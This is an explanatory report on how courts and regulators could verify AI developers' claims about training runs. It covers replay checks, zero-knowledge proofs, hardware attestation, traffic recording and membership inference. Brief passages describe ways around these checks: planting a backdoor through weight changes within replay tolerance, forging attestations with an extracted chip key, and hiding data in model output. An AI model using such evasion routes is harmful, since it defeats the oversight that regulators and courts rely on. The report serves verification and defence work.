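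The formula holds only if the verifier chooses segments at random after the developer has committed to the transcript. A developer that could predict the choice would falsify only the other segments. Every false segment must also fail when replayed. If only half of them do, the chance of catching the developer falls to 78 per cent.

The result depends most on $f$, the fraction of segments that are false, which the verifier doesn't know. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion come from undeclared pirated books. If it confines the books to their own segments, about 0.07 per cent of the segments are false, and 300 replays have only an 18 per cent chance of finding one. If it spreads the books evenly, every segment is false and the first replay might expose the false declaration. But each segment then differs from the declared one by less than a thousandth of its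 data, and the resulting difference may be too small for the verifier to notice.

### Rounding, and room to cheat

Repeated training gives different results because chips keep a limited number of digits, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, since 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip divides a long sum among many small processors and, in its fastest mode, adds their results in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) traces much of the variation between runs to this uncontrolled order. The number of chips matters too. In *CertiSum* (2026), splitting a model across four chips instead of two changed some of the words it predicted, before any training had taken place.

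A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, so a dishonest difference of the same size also passes. Choi and colleagues warned that somebody could use small changes to the model weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Small changes can also add up. If the tolerance at each of 200 checkpoints is 1 per cent of the distance between two unrelated models, a developer that always changed the weights in the same direction could in principle move the model by twice the full distance. Later training might undo some of this, but a verifier couldn't count on it.

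If replays match exactly, the tolerance can be zero. Programmers have long had a deterministic mode that makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine with the same software. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, guarantees this only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A verifier with different chips needs results that match to the last bit across different hardware, which *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls bitwise reproducibility. The OPEN-1B model comes with software for auditing any step of its pre-training on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or an Apple computer. CertiSum is meant to provide the same property for training with 4-bit numbers, which is even more sensitive to how developers divide the work.

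Larger developers are also moving towards deterministic training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic end to end. In 2021, Jia and colleagues treated the noise as irreducible and concluded that nobody could reproduce a whole run. It now looks more like something a developer can remove by accepting slower training. DASH reports that deterministic mode reduces speed by up to 37.9 per cent, and offers a schedule that makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times faster.

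### Commitments made during training

Newer designs build the record while the model is training. The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) commits to the data used in each update, along with a short numerical summary of the model weights before and after the update. It computes the summary by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random directions. It then replays about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. A developer could leave the summary unchanged only by altering a great many numbers at once, and such changes are easier to find by replaying updates.

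Each false update therefore has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed. The earlier formula applies with the roles exchanged, so if 300 updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is 95 per cent, however long the run is. Liu and Sharma's measured detection rates matched their theory almost exactly. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the system lengthened training of the largest by at most 19 per cent. Unlike the 2023 memory test, it reliably detected added data, at least in the amounts a saboteur would need to change a model's behaviour.

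The weak point is the checking program. In the practical version, it runs on the developer's own computer in a disguised form meant to stop the developer from copying or altering it. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the disguise will work. That seems reasonable for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a company facing a large damages claim would have the motive and the engineers to reverse-engineer the program.

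*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on the customer's data. The customer never receives the model weights, so it can't tell whether the provider did the work. The paper's system, AFTune, divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During fine-tuning, the provider sends the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. Later the customer picks some blocks at random to be recomputed on the provider's premises. The recomputation runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, which returns only the verdict.

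Each block is small enough to fit in the protected memory, which couldn't hold the whole model. Jin and colleagues report low overhead during training. But the comparison still uses a tolerance. The chain also starts from a hash of the base model that the provider publishes, so a customer learns nothing about how the provider trained that model.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training run, the statement would be that running a certain algorithm on the data behind one commitment produces the model weights behind another. The verifier would see the commitments and the proof, but not the data or the weights. Such proofs are usually also succinct, meaning short and quick to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people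 in the cryptocurrency business often call a proof "ZK" when it is only succinct.

It may seem odd that checking a computation can be much cheaper than doing it. A simple case is the multiplication of two tables of numbers, which makes up most of the work in training. Suppose a developer claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

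Once the developer has made the claim, the verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 1), and multiplies both sides by it. Multiplying the second table by the pair gives (11, 15), and multiplying the first table by that gives (41, 93). Multiplying the claimed answer by (1, 1) also gives (41, 93). If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the result would have been (42, 93), which doesn't match. For large tables, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this sort and also hide the numbers.

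Making the proof is the computationally demanding part. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the published resource requirements of several systems, including one by Garg and others for logistic regression (a very simple statistical model) and two for image classifiers, ZKAudit and Kaizen. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the largest model for which researchers have proved a training step. It uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

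| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | 4 minutes |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run lasted 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps with Kaizen would take about six months, even for a model less than a tenth the size of theirs. The verifier could check each step in only 0.13 seconds. VeriLoRA is closer to practical use, since proving 1,000 steps would take about three days, but it doesn't cover the pre-training that produced the original model.

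To avoid the computation needed to prove training, Liang and colleagues test the finished model instead. The developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Based on measurements of the separate parts, the researchers estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof would stop a developer from swapping models after seeing the test, but a model trained on pirated books could pass as easily as any other. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

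### The 36-month estimate

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that a working prototype for the largest runs could be ready in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. They expect designing, certifying and installing special verification chips to take six to ten years.

Existing proof systems convert a model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding. They can't use the shortcut with the random pair, because rounding can make the two sides differ even when the answer is right, so they would rely on sampling instead.

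Before the run, the developer commits to its data, its starting model weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's device on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines. This independent record makes it harder for the developer to invent consistent results for a run that never happened. The auditor then picks a step and some random entries in a table of results. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves in zero knowledge that the entries are correct and match the earlier hashes. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the table is about $10^{-20}$, by the same formula as before.

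The design could also provide an upper bound on compute. The developer would declare a maximum number of FLOP in advance, and each proof would add the current step to a running total. Once the total passed the maximum, the developer could not produce any more valid proofs. The bound would apply only to the recorded run, so it would not cover a second run in a building without the auditor's device.

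Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer would pay 2 to 10 per cent extra on a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that is the cost of determinism, a figure they take from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The estimate excludes the extra cost of determinism when developers split individual layers across several chips, which would need software that doesn't exist yet. On their figures, proving one whole step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours, and 300 such proofs would use roughly a fifth as many chip-hours as the run itself. Auditors would therefore have to examine most steps only in part, and on that basis they put the cost of verification at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

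The title's "is possible" is stronger than the evidence so far. The paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a language model of even a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. The first version also leaves out mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, and runs spread over several data centres, which together make up much of current practice.

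Exact checking would bring a new difficulty, because chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. At the rates operators of large data centres have observed, a run of this size would contain between a hundred and a thousand such faults. A developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them, and the paper leaves open how an auditor would tell the difference.

### What a judge would ask about the method

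In an American court, an expert would normally have to present any of these results, so the judge would apply Rule 702. Judges often use the factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The list is flexible, and a method can fall short on one factor and still be admissible. In 1999 the Court extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts.

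Re-execution is easy to test, since anyone can make a false transcript and see whether it passes. Proof-of-learning failed this kind of test, and its failure should make judges cautious. In 2021 an expert could have cited a published method with successful experiments and a mathematical argument that forgery would take too much computation. Within about a year, other researchers had forged the proofs.

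General acceptance varies with the method. Nobody seriously disputes that repeating a calculation is a fair way to check it, so an exact replay would probably satisfy most judges. Cryptographers accept zero-knowledge proofs as a technique, but no one has yet produced one for a frontier training run. The memory test rests on a pattern that its inventors called suggestive and wanted others to study further. It seems better suited to choosing which segments to replay than to proving anything on its own.

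Few standards exist. Jia and colleagues suggested that the law could set the tolerance and the number of replays. The EU's minimum contents for technical documentation include neither. Without such standards, each side's expert can choose a tolerance that suits the client.

The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy. Researchers have measured how often their methods catch the false transcripts they thought of, but a developer can read their papers and invent another kind. Forensic science doesn't usually have this problem, because a blood sample doesn't adapt to the laboratory's procedures. The potential error in the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof is tiny. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for theirs, so a forger would need on the order of $2^{127}$ operations, though this figure doesn't cover mistakes in the software.

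Suppose the publisher's expert replays 300 random segments of the developer's run and every one matches exactly. She can tell the jury that if 1 per cent of the segments had been false, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the developer could still have used some of the publisher's later articles, because a few thousand would fit easily into a single segment she didn't replay.

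## What does a hardware attestation certify?

An expert who replays 300 segments of a training run leaves the rest unchecked. A program that hashed every batch during the run would cover all of it, but the program would run on the developer's machines, so the verifier would need evidence that nobody had altered it. Remote attestation provides this kind of evidence. A chip signs a report of the software loaded on it, and someone elsewhere checks the report.

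The software runs in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Chip makers sell this as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to process sensitive data on rented machines without letting the cloud company read it.

### From the factory to the signed report

Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each AI chip during manufacture, and no software on the machine can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware (built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, then starts an isolated virtual machine and computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads there.

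The verifier sends a fresh random number to the main processor and the AI chip, and each signs a report that includes it. The number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The verifier then checks the signatures and compares the measurements in the reports with the values it expects. The owner of the data or model weights sends the decryption keys only after these checks.

| Step | Whom the verifier must trust |
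|---|---|
| Nvidia puts the key in the chip | Nvidia, to have kept the key secret and built the chip without a hidden flaw |
| The chip loads signed firmware | Nvidia, to have signed only sound firmware |
| The main processor measures the software | Intel or AMD, for the same reasons |
| Both chips sign their reports | Whoever has had the machine, not to have extracted a key |
| A service compares the reports with reference values | Nvidia, if the verifier uses its service and its list |
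| The verifier looks up the expected hash of the training program | Whoever read the program's code and supplied the hash |

A verifier who distrusts Nvidia can verify little. The last row is a separate problem. If the training code is public, the verifier can build the program and compute the hash without help. Developers of large models usually keep this code secret, so an independent reviewer would have to read it in confidence. Without such a review, a matching measurement shows only that the developer ran the program it named, not what the program does.

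### What the signature covers

A valid report certifies that a particular program started on a particular genuine chip. Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at start-up, but a training run may continue for weeks. For the rest of the run, the verifier relies on hardware isolation to protect the program from changes. The verifier also needs a new report each time a machine restarts after a fault.

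The program can add its own statements to the report. It can hash the training data files as it reads them, hash the model weights it writes at the end, and have the chip sign these hashes together with the measurement. Aguirre and Millet's prototype worked roughly this way. The verifier then learns that this program read these files and produced these model weights. If the reviewer has also confirmed that the program cannot take in data any other way, the report supports the claim that no other data went into this particular run.

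The attestation report doesn't show where the files came from, so a developer could feed in documents written by an undeclared model. It also contains no information about other machines, so attested runs give a regulator only a lower bound on the developer's compute.

### How many chips one attestation covers

Recent sources disagree about whether the protection extends beyond a single AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrote in April 2026 that it did not, relying on an older source. That had been true of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a while. Nvidia (2025) listed only a single-chip mode for its B200 in its August 2025 release notes, although its white paper from the same month already described an eight-chip mode. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the company promised the eight-chip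 mode for a later release, and a user then confirmed that it worked with a newer driver.

One protected virtual machine can now include up to eight Blackwell chips, with encrypted links between them. Eight of the older Hopper chips can also share a virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is supposed to extend the protection to a whole rack, which VentureBeat describes as 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Mitchell reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026) that cloud companies had racks running in July, and Patrizio reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) that CoreWeave was offering them to customers by October. Neither mentions whether customers can use the rack-wide protection yet, so eight chips is the safer figure for current practice.

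A run on 10,000 Blackwell chips would therefore produce reports from 1,250 separate servers. The verifier would have to establish that these servers worked on the same run and that each report came from the server doing the work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that the industry still had to work out how to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part.

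*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the best public measurements of how much confidential computing slows down AI chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low numbers, but they describe their set-up in detail. They ran the same jobs on one server of eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. With the protection on, answering users' requests was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 per cent slower with bad ones. Nvidia's own tests on a later chip, the B300, found performance losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent.

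Training slows down more, because the chips constantly exchange results and must encrypt them. With 16-bit numbers, a step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an increase of 13 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size slowed by 11 per cent. With 8-bit numbers, the first model slowed by 24 per cent. These figures are for a single server. Between servers, the protected mode blocks the usual direct transfer from one AI chip's memory to another's, so data has to pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting delay, which for a large run could exceed the slowdown within a server.

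Developers with older chips can protect only the main processor. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, tried this for differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the model. Running everything on the protected processor made language model training eight to nine times slower. They instead let unprotected AI chips do the heavy computation and had the processor recompute random samples of it, which added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time.

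Under this arrangement, a company could still train a second model without the noise, outside the protected environment, and return false results that pull the official model towards it. In Ge and colleagues' tests, tampering with fewer than 50 steps, or about 1 per cent of a run at most, gained the cheater little. They don't rule out that a cleverer attack would gain more.

### A named test on a named model

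Attestation is already practical for smaller jobs, such as proving a test result. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. The developer, which won't share its model weights, and the auditor, which won't share its test questions, then each send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment. The environment decrypts the files, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

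Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to an AI chip. To fit the available memory, they used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with its numbers rounded to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests of general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies.

| | Rounded model in the enclave | Original model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
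| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (similarity score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as an AI chip, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Most of the extra cost came from not using an AI chip, and they expect a version with a protected AI chip to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

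The lower scores matter because the statement certifies only the rounded model's result. The design therefore includes a separate attested step that rounds the model and signs the hashes of both versions. A regulator can confirm that the rounded model came from the original, but must still judge whether 51.4 per cent is a fair score for the original.

Keeping the questions secret from the developer during the test protects future tests, but it doesn't prove that the developer had never trained on leaked copies. The parties also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the questions.

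### When the developer owns the machine

People with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial protections of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover. That limit is reasonable for the product's main market, where the customer fears a curious administrator or a hacked operating system and the cloud company has its reputation to protect.

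The limit is more serious for claims about training runs. The developer, whose honesty is in question, can keep the chips in a locked building for years if it owns the data centre. It might also be able to use a key extracted from one genuine chip to sign reports about computations that never took place. An attestation from the developer's own machines is therefore good evidence against accidents and tampering by a few employees, but weaker evidence against a decision by the company to falsify the record.

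Renting the machines gives more protection, because the cloud company has them and the developer would need its help to attack them. That protection is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the developer. If the developer owns the machines, the verifier needs seals, cameras or inspections.

### A second processor to watch the first

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware for this harder case. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip would monitor it, and a secure enclosure around both would reveal or resist tampering. In the stronger version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust data the AI chip reports about itself. The design would be open source so that rival companies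 or governments could check it for back doors.

Guarantee processors could count the FLOP that each chip performs (on-chip metering) and combine the counts for a run without double counting. This would help with negative claims about compute. Suppose the processors on 10,000 chips record a total of $1.03 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a month, and the developer can account for $1.02 \times 10^{25}$. Any hidden run on those chips that month used at most $10^{23}$ FLOP. Chips without a guarantee processor would not be counted, so a regulator would also need a register of chips.

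Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, and Ansari discusses using them as a cheaper meter. He considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for finding faults and control software can access them. Nvidia also switches off its performance counters in the full confidential mode, because they could reveal what a protected program is doing. The counters are therefore currently unavailable in the mode that produces a trustworthy report of the software. The training program could count its own steps, but the count would be only as reliable as the program's code.

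Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee processors to new chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the largest models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Older chips would therefore stay useful for those models for 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing machines, for instance by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network, would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip it is supposed to monitor.

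### Recording the traffic

Two governments that distrust each other may not find any chip maker that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes putting a recording device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes everything that goes in or out and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation to check that the declared model gives the recorded output.

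The verifier sees only hashes. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the developer can check that no secrets leak. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites adjustable parts of their headers, where somebody could hide information. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks give the verifier a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

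The device can't detect a hidden training run inside the building, but it is meant to make such a run useless, because the new model's weights or answers couldn't leave without creating traffic that the developer would later have to explain. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* develops this idea into a limit on how much hidden data the output can carry. The better a permitted computation predicts each word of output, the less data the output can hide. If a cluster sends out a billion tokens a day and each could conceal a tenth of a bit, 12.5 megabytes of hidden data could leave daily. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters, stored in 800 gigabytes, would take about 175 years to smuggle out, although several thousand pages of text could leave each day.

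A traffic record might also help to test claims about training data, since an undeclared dataset has to enter the building. But Cankaya and colleagues designed the device mainly for a data centre that answers customers' requests, and they assume that somebody else is watching the building for extra cables and radio links. The record would miss a dataset that an employee carried in on a disk. It would also miss an undeclared second data centre, a problem they leave to others.

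They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The verification facility is a larger project because it has to repeat AI computations precisely enough to distinguish a small deception from rounding error.

### Ready and unready hardware

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms into classes by how soon anyone could use them. Some have versions in more than one class. Seven of the mechanisms monitor the use of chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules.

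| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, software that checks a chip's location, attestation built on commercial products |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, guarantee processors, proofs of training, attestation that withstands a hostile government |
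| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

Most of the usable mechanisms monitor companies or restrict their access to chips. Mechanisms that would let rival states verify a treaty are mostly still being researched. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He gives attestation of whole training runs a low rating, partly because it did not support several chips together. Groups of eight are now supported, but his concern about physical attack still applies.

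He argues that designers should give up on tamper-proof devices and aim for tamper-evident ones, which show afterwards that someone has interfered with them. A company trying to dodge a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing methods can address. A government with a specialised laboratory can probably get into any chip, but doing so secretly to thousands of chips would be very expensive. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites but can't physically prevent it. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for claims about the past. They think a promise about future use needs more, such as an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in.

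The argument is convincing for metering, because a cheater would have to tamper with many devices. A developer hiding a tenth of its computation would need to alter the meters on roughly a tenth of its chips, and inspectors who examined 30 chips at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered meter. The argument is less convincing for signed reports if a single extracted key is enough to forge them, because 30 random inspections among 10,000 chips would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including the chip whose key was extracted. Tying each key to a registered machine in a known place would help, because the forger would then have to explain which machine had done all the work.

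### Questioning the signer

In an American court, an attestation would play a similar role to a written certificate under Rule 902(13). It has some advantages over a certificate signed by an engineer. The engineer's salary or shares may depend on the case, and the engineer may be relying on a two-year-old memory, while the chip measures the software as it loads.

The other side in a lawsuit can question a person who signs a certificate, but it can't question a chip. In the lawsuit over articles used after 30 June, the publisher's lawyer could ask the engineer why she chose that version of the training program, who had keys to the server room and whether the company had other clusters. The chip's report doesn't cover any of these matters.

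The developer would still need people to explain the attestation to the court, and no single witness is likely to know enough. Its engineer can say which program she launched and how she checked the signatures. She doesn't know how Nvidia guards its keys, and an Nvidia employee who does has probably never been inside the developer's data centre. Either witness could be mistaken or lie about whether another team continued the training in July, but the publisher's lawyer could ask them who else would know.

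## How can claims about training data be tested?

Before the publisher's lawyer questions anyone about July, she can read the training data summaries that EU and California law require the developer to post. She would not learn from either one whether the developer used a particular article, or when it stopped using the publisher's archive.

### What developers publish

EU providers fill in a form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data it used of that kind (text, images, audio or video) and describe its other public datasets in general terms. For pages it collected with its own crawler, it lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. For material that rightsholders licensed commercially, it only has to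 confirm that licences exist and tick the kinds of content covered. It reports the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one spans a factor of ten thousand, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

These limits let developers leave a lot of their data unnamed. If a developer takes text from 5 million domains, it lists 500,000 of them, and the owners of the other 4.5 million won't find their sites on the list. The 10 billion tokens of pirated books in the earlier example could also go unnamed. If the developer downloaded them as a ready-made public collection, it would have to name that collection only if its public text datasets totaled less than about 330 billion tokens.

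The European Commission left out a list of works because the AI Act requires only a "summary". The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, and the fine for a breach can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission says the office won't check whether specific content went into a model, which is the check copyright holders most want.

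California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, lists twelve topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data is under copyright, when the developer collected it, and when the developer first used it. The publisher in the July dispute needs the date of last use, which isn't on the list. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law specifies no penalties or enforcement procedure. McConihe and Cohen (2026), in *California’s GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, add that it may not oblige developers to verify where their data came from. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their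 training data?*

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he didn't believe that no consumer could make use of the information. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and thought that further litigation might show high-level summaries to be of limited use. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, so developers must still publish.

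If California allows the summaries to be vaguer, xAI's complaint about trade secrets becomes weaker, but the state also has a harder time arguing that consumers learn anything from the summaries.

### A summary with the originals open

American courts accept summaries only if the other side can examine the underlying records, a condition that neither law imposes. Under Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too bulky to examine in court. It must let the other parties examine or copy the originals at a reasonable time and place, and the judge must ensure that they have a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary. The originals needn't come into evidence, so the jury may see only the summary, such as one page that an accountant has prepared from 40,000 invoices.

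A developer therefore couldn't use its published summary to prove what was in its dataset without opening the dataset. The publisher could use the same summary against the developer much more easily. Rule 1007, reprinted in *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), lets a party prove a record's content with its opponent's written statement, without accounting for the original. The publisher could therefore treat a summary that lists a pirated library as an admission, but the developer would prove very little with a summary that lists none.

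A regulator could apply the same condition without making anything public. Someone bound to secrecy would draw documents at random from the dataset and check whether the summary covers each one. If 2 per cent of the documents came from an undisclosed source, a sample of 200 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to about 13 per cent for the pirated books, which make up only 0.07 per cent of the documents.

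### Does the model recognise the text?

Someone with no access to the dataset can test the finished model. Membership inference estimates whether a given text was in the training data, using the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has trained on. Choi and colleagues used the same effect, but they also had the developer's checkpoints and transcript, which an outsider normally lacks.

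Predictable text complicates these tests. A model can predict a standard rental contract well without having trained on it, and may predict a strange poem poorly despite having trained on it. Concluding from the contract's predictability that the developer trained on it would be a false positive.

For some time, published results looked better than they were. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the unseen ones. Other researchers then built a simple word-counting program that did not use the model. By learning to tell old articles from new ones, it identified 94.7 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others, far better than any real attack on that benchmark.

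Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of open models whose training order is public. They took a checkpoint from late in the first pass through the data and compared text the model had just trained on with text it had not yet reached in the same shuffled dataset. They scored six published methods by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores as more familiar than a random unseen one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. They note that a stronger method has worked on this kind of data, but it requires training many comparison models, which is extremely expensive.

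The most careful measurement so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo 2 1B model, so the researchers could repeat an official training stage of 50 billion tokens in the original order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to replace a piece of the official data, leaving the other out. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had trained on the same data without the replacements.

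Training once on a new document raised the probability the model gave each of the document's tokens by about 2 per cent on average. With the ideal comparison model, the AUC was 0.767, where 0.5 is chance. But individual documents vary so much that a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of unseen documents caught 3.8 per cent of the ones used in training. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text caught 31.4 per cent. Without a comparison model, the methods had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

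Suppose the publisher tests 10,000 articles with the 3.8 per cent version, and the developer used 100 of them. The test flags about 4 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so roughly 96 per cent of the accusations are false. If the developer had used half of the articles, the test would flag 190 correctly and 50 wrongly. The strength of a positive result as evidence therefore depends heavily on how likely the use was beforehand, which the parties usually dispute.

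Testing a whole collection works much better because the random variation averages out. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the checkpoint saved before that stage. The publisher might well obtain such a checkpoint through the court, and 87 articles is a manageable number.

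The calculation assumes that the developer used every article in the collection. If it used one in ten, the average effect is a tenth as large, and the publisher needs about a hundred times as many pairs. The publisher also needs matching articles that nobody could have trained on, such as unpublished drafts. Banaei and colleagues found that the altered training improved the model even on scientific papers they had never inserted, because it became better at scientific papers in general. This improvement was larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper. Without the matching articles, the publisher could wrongly conclude that a developer had trained on articles that nobody had used.

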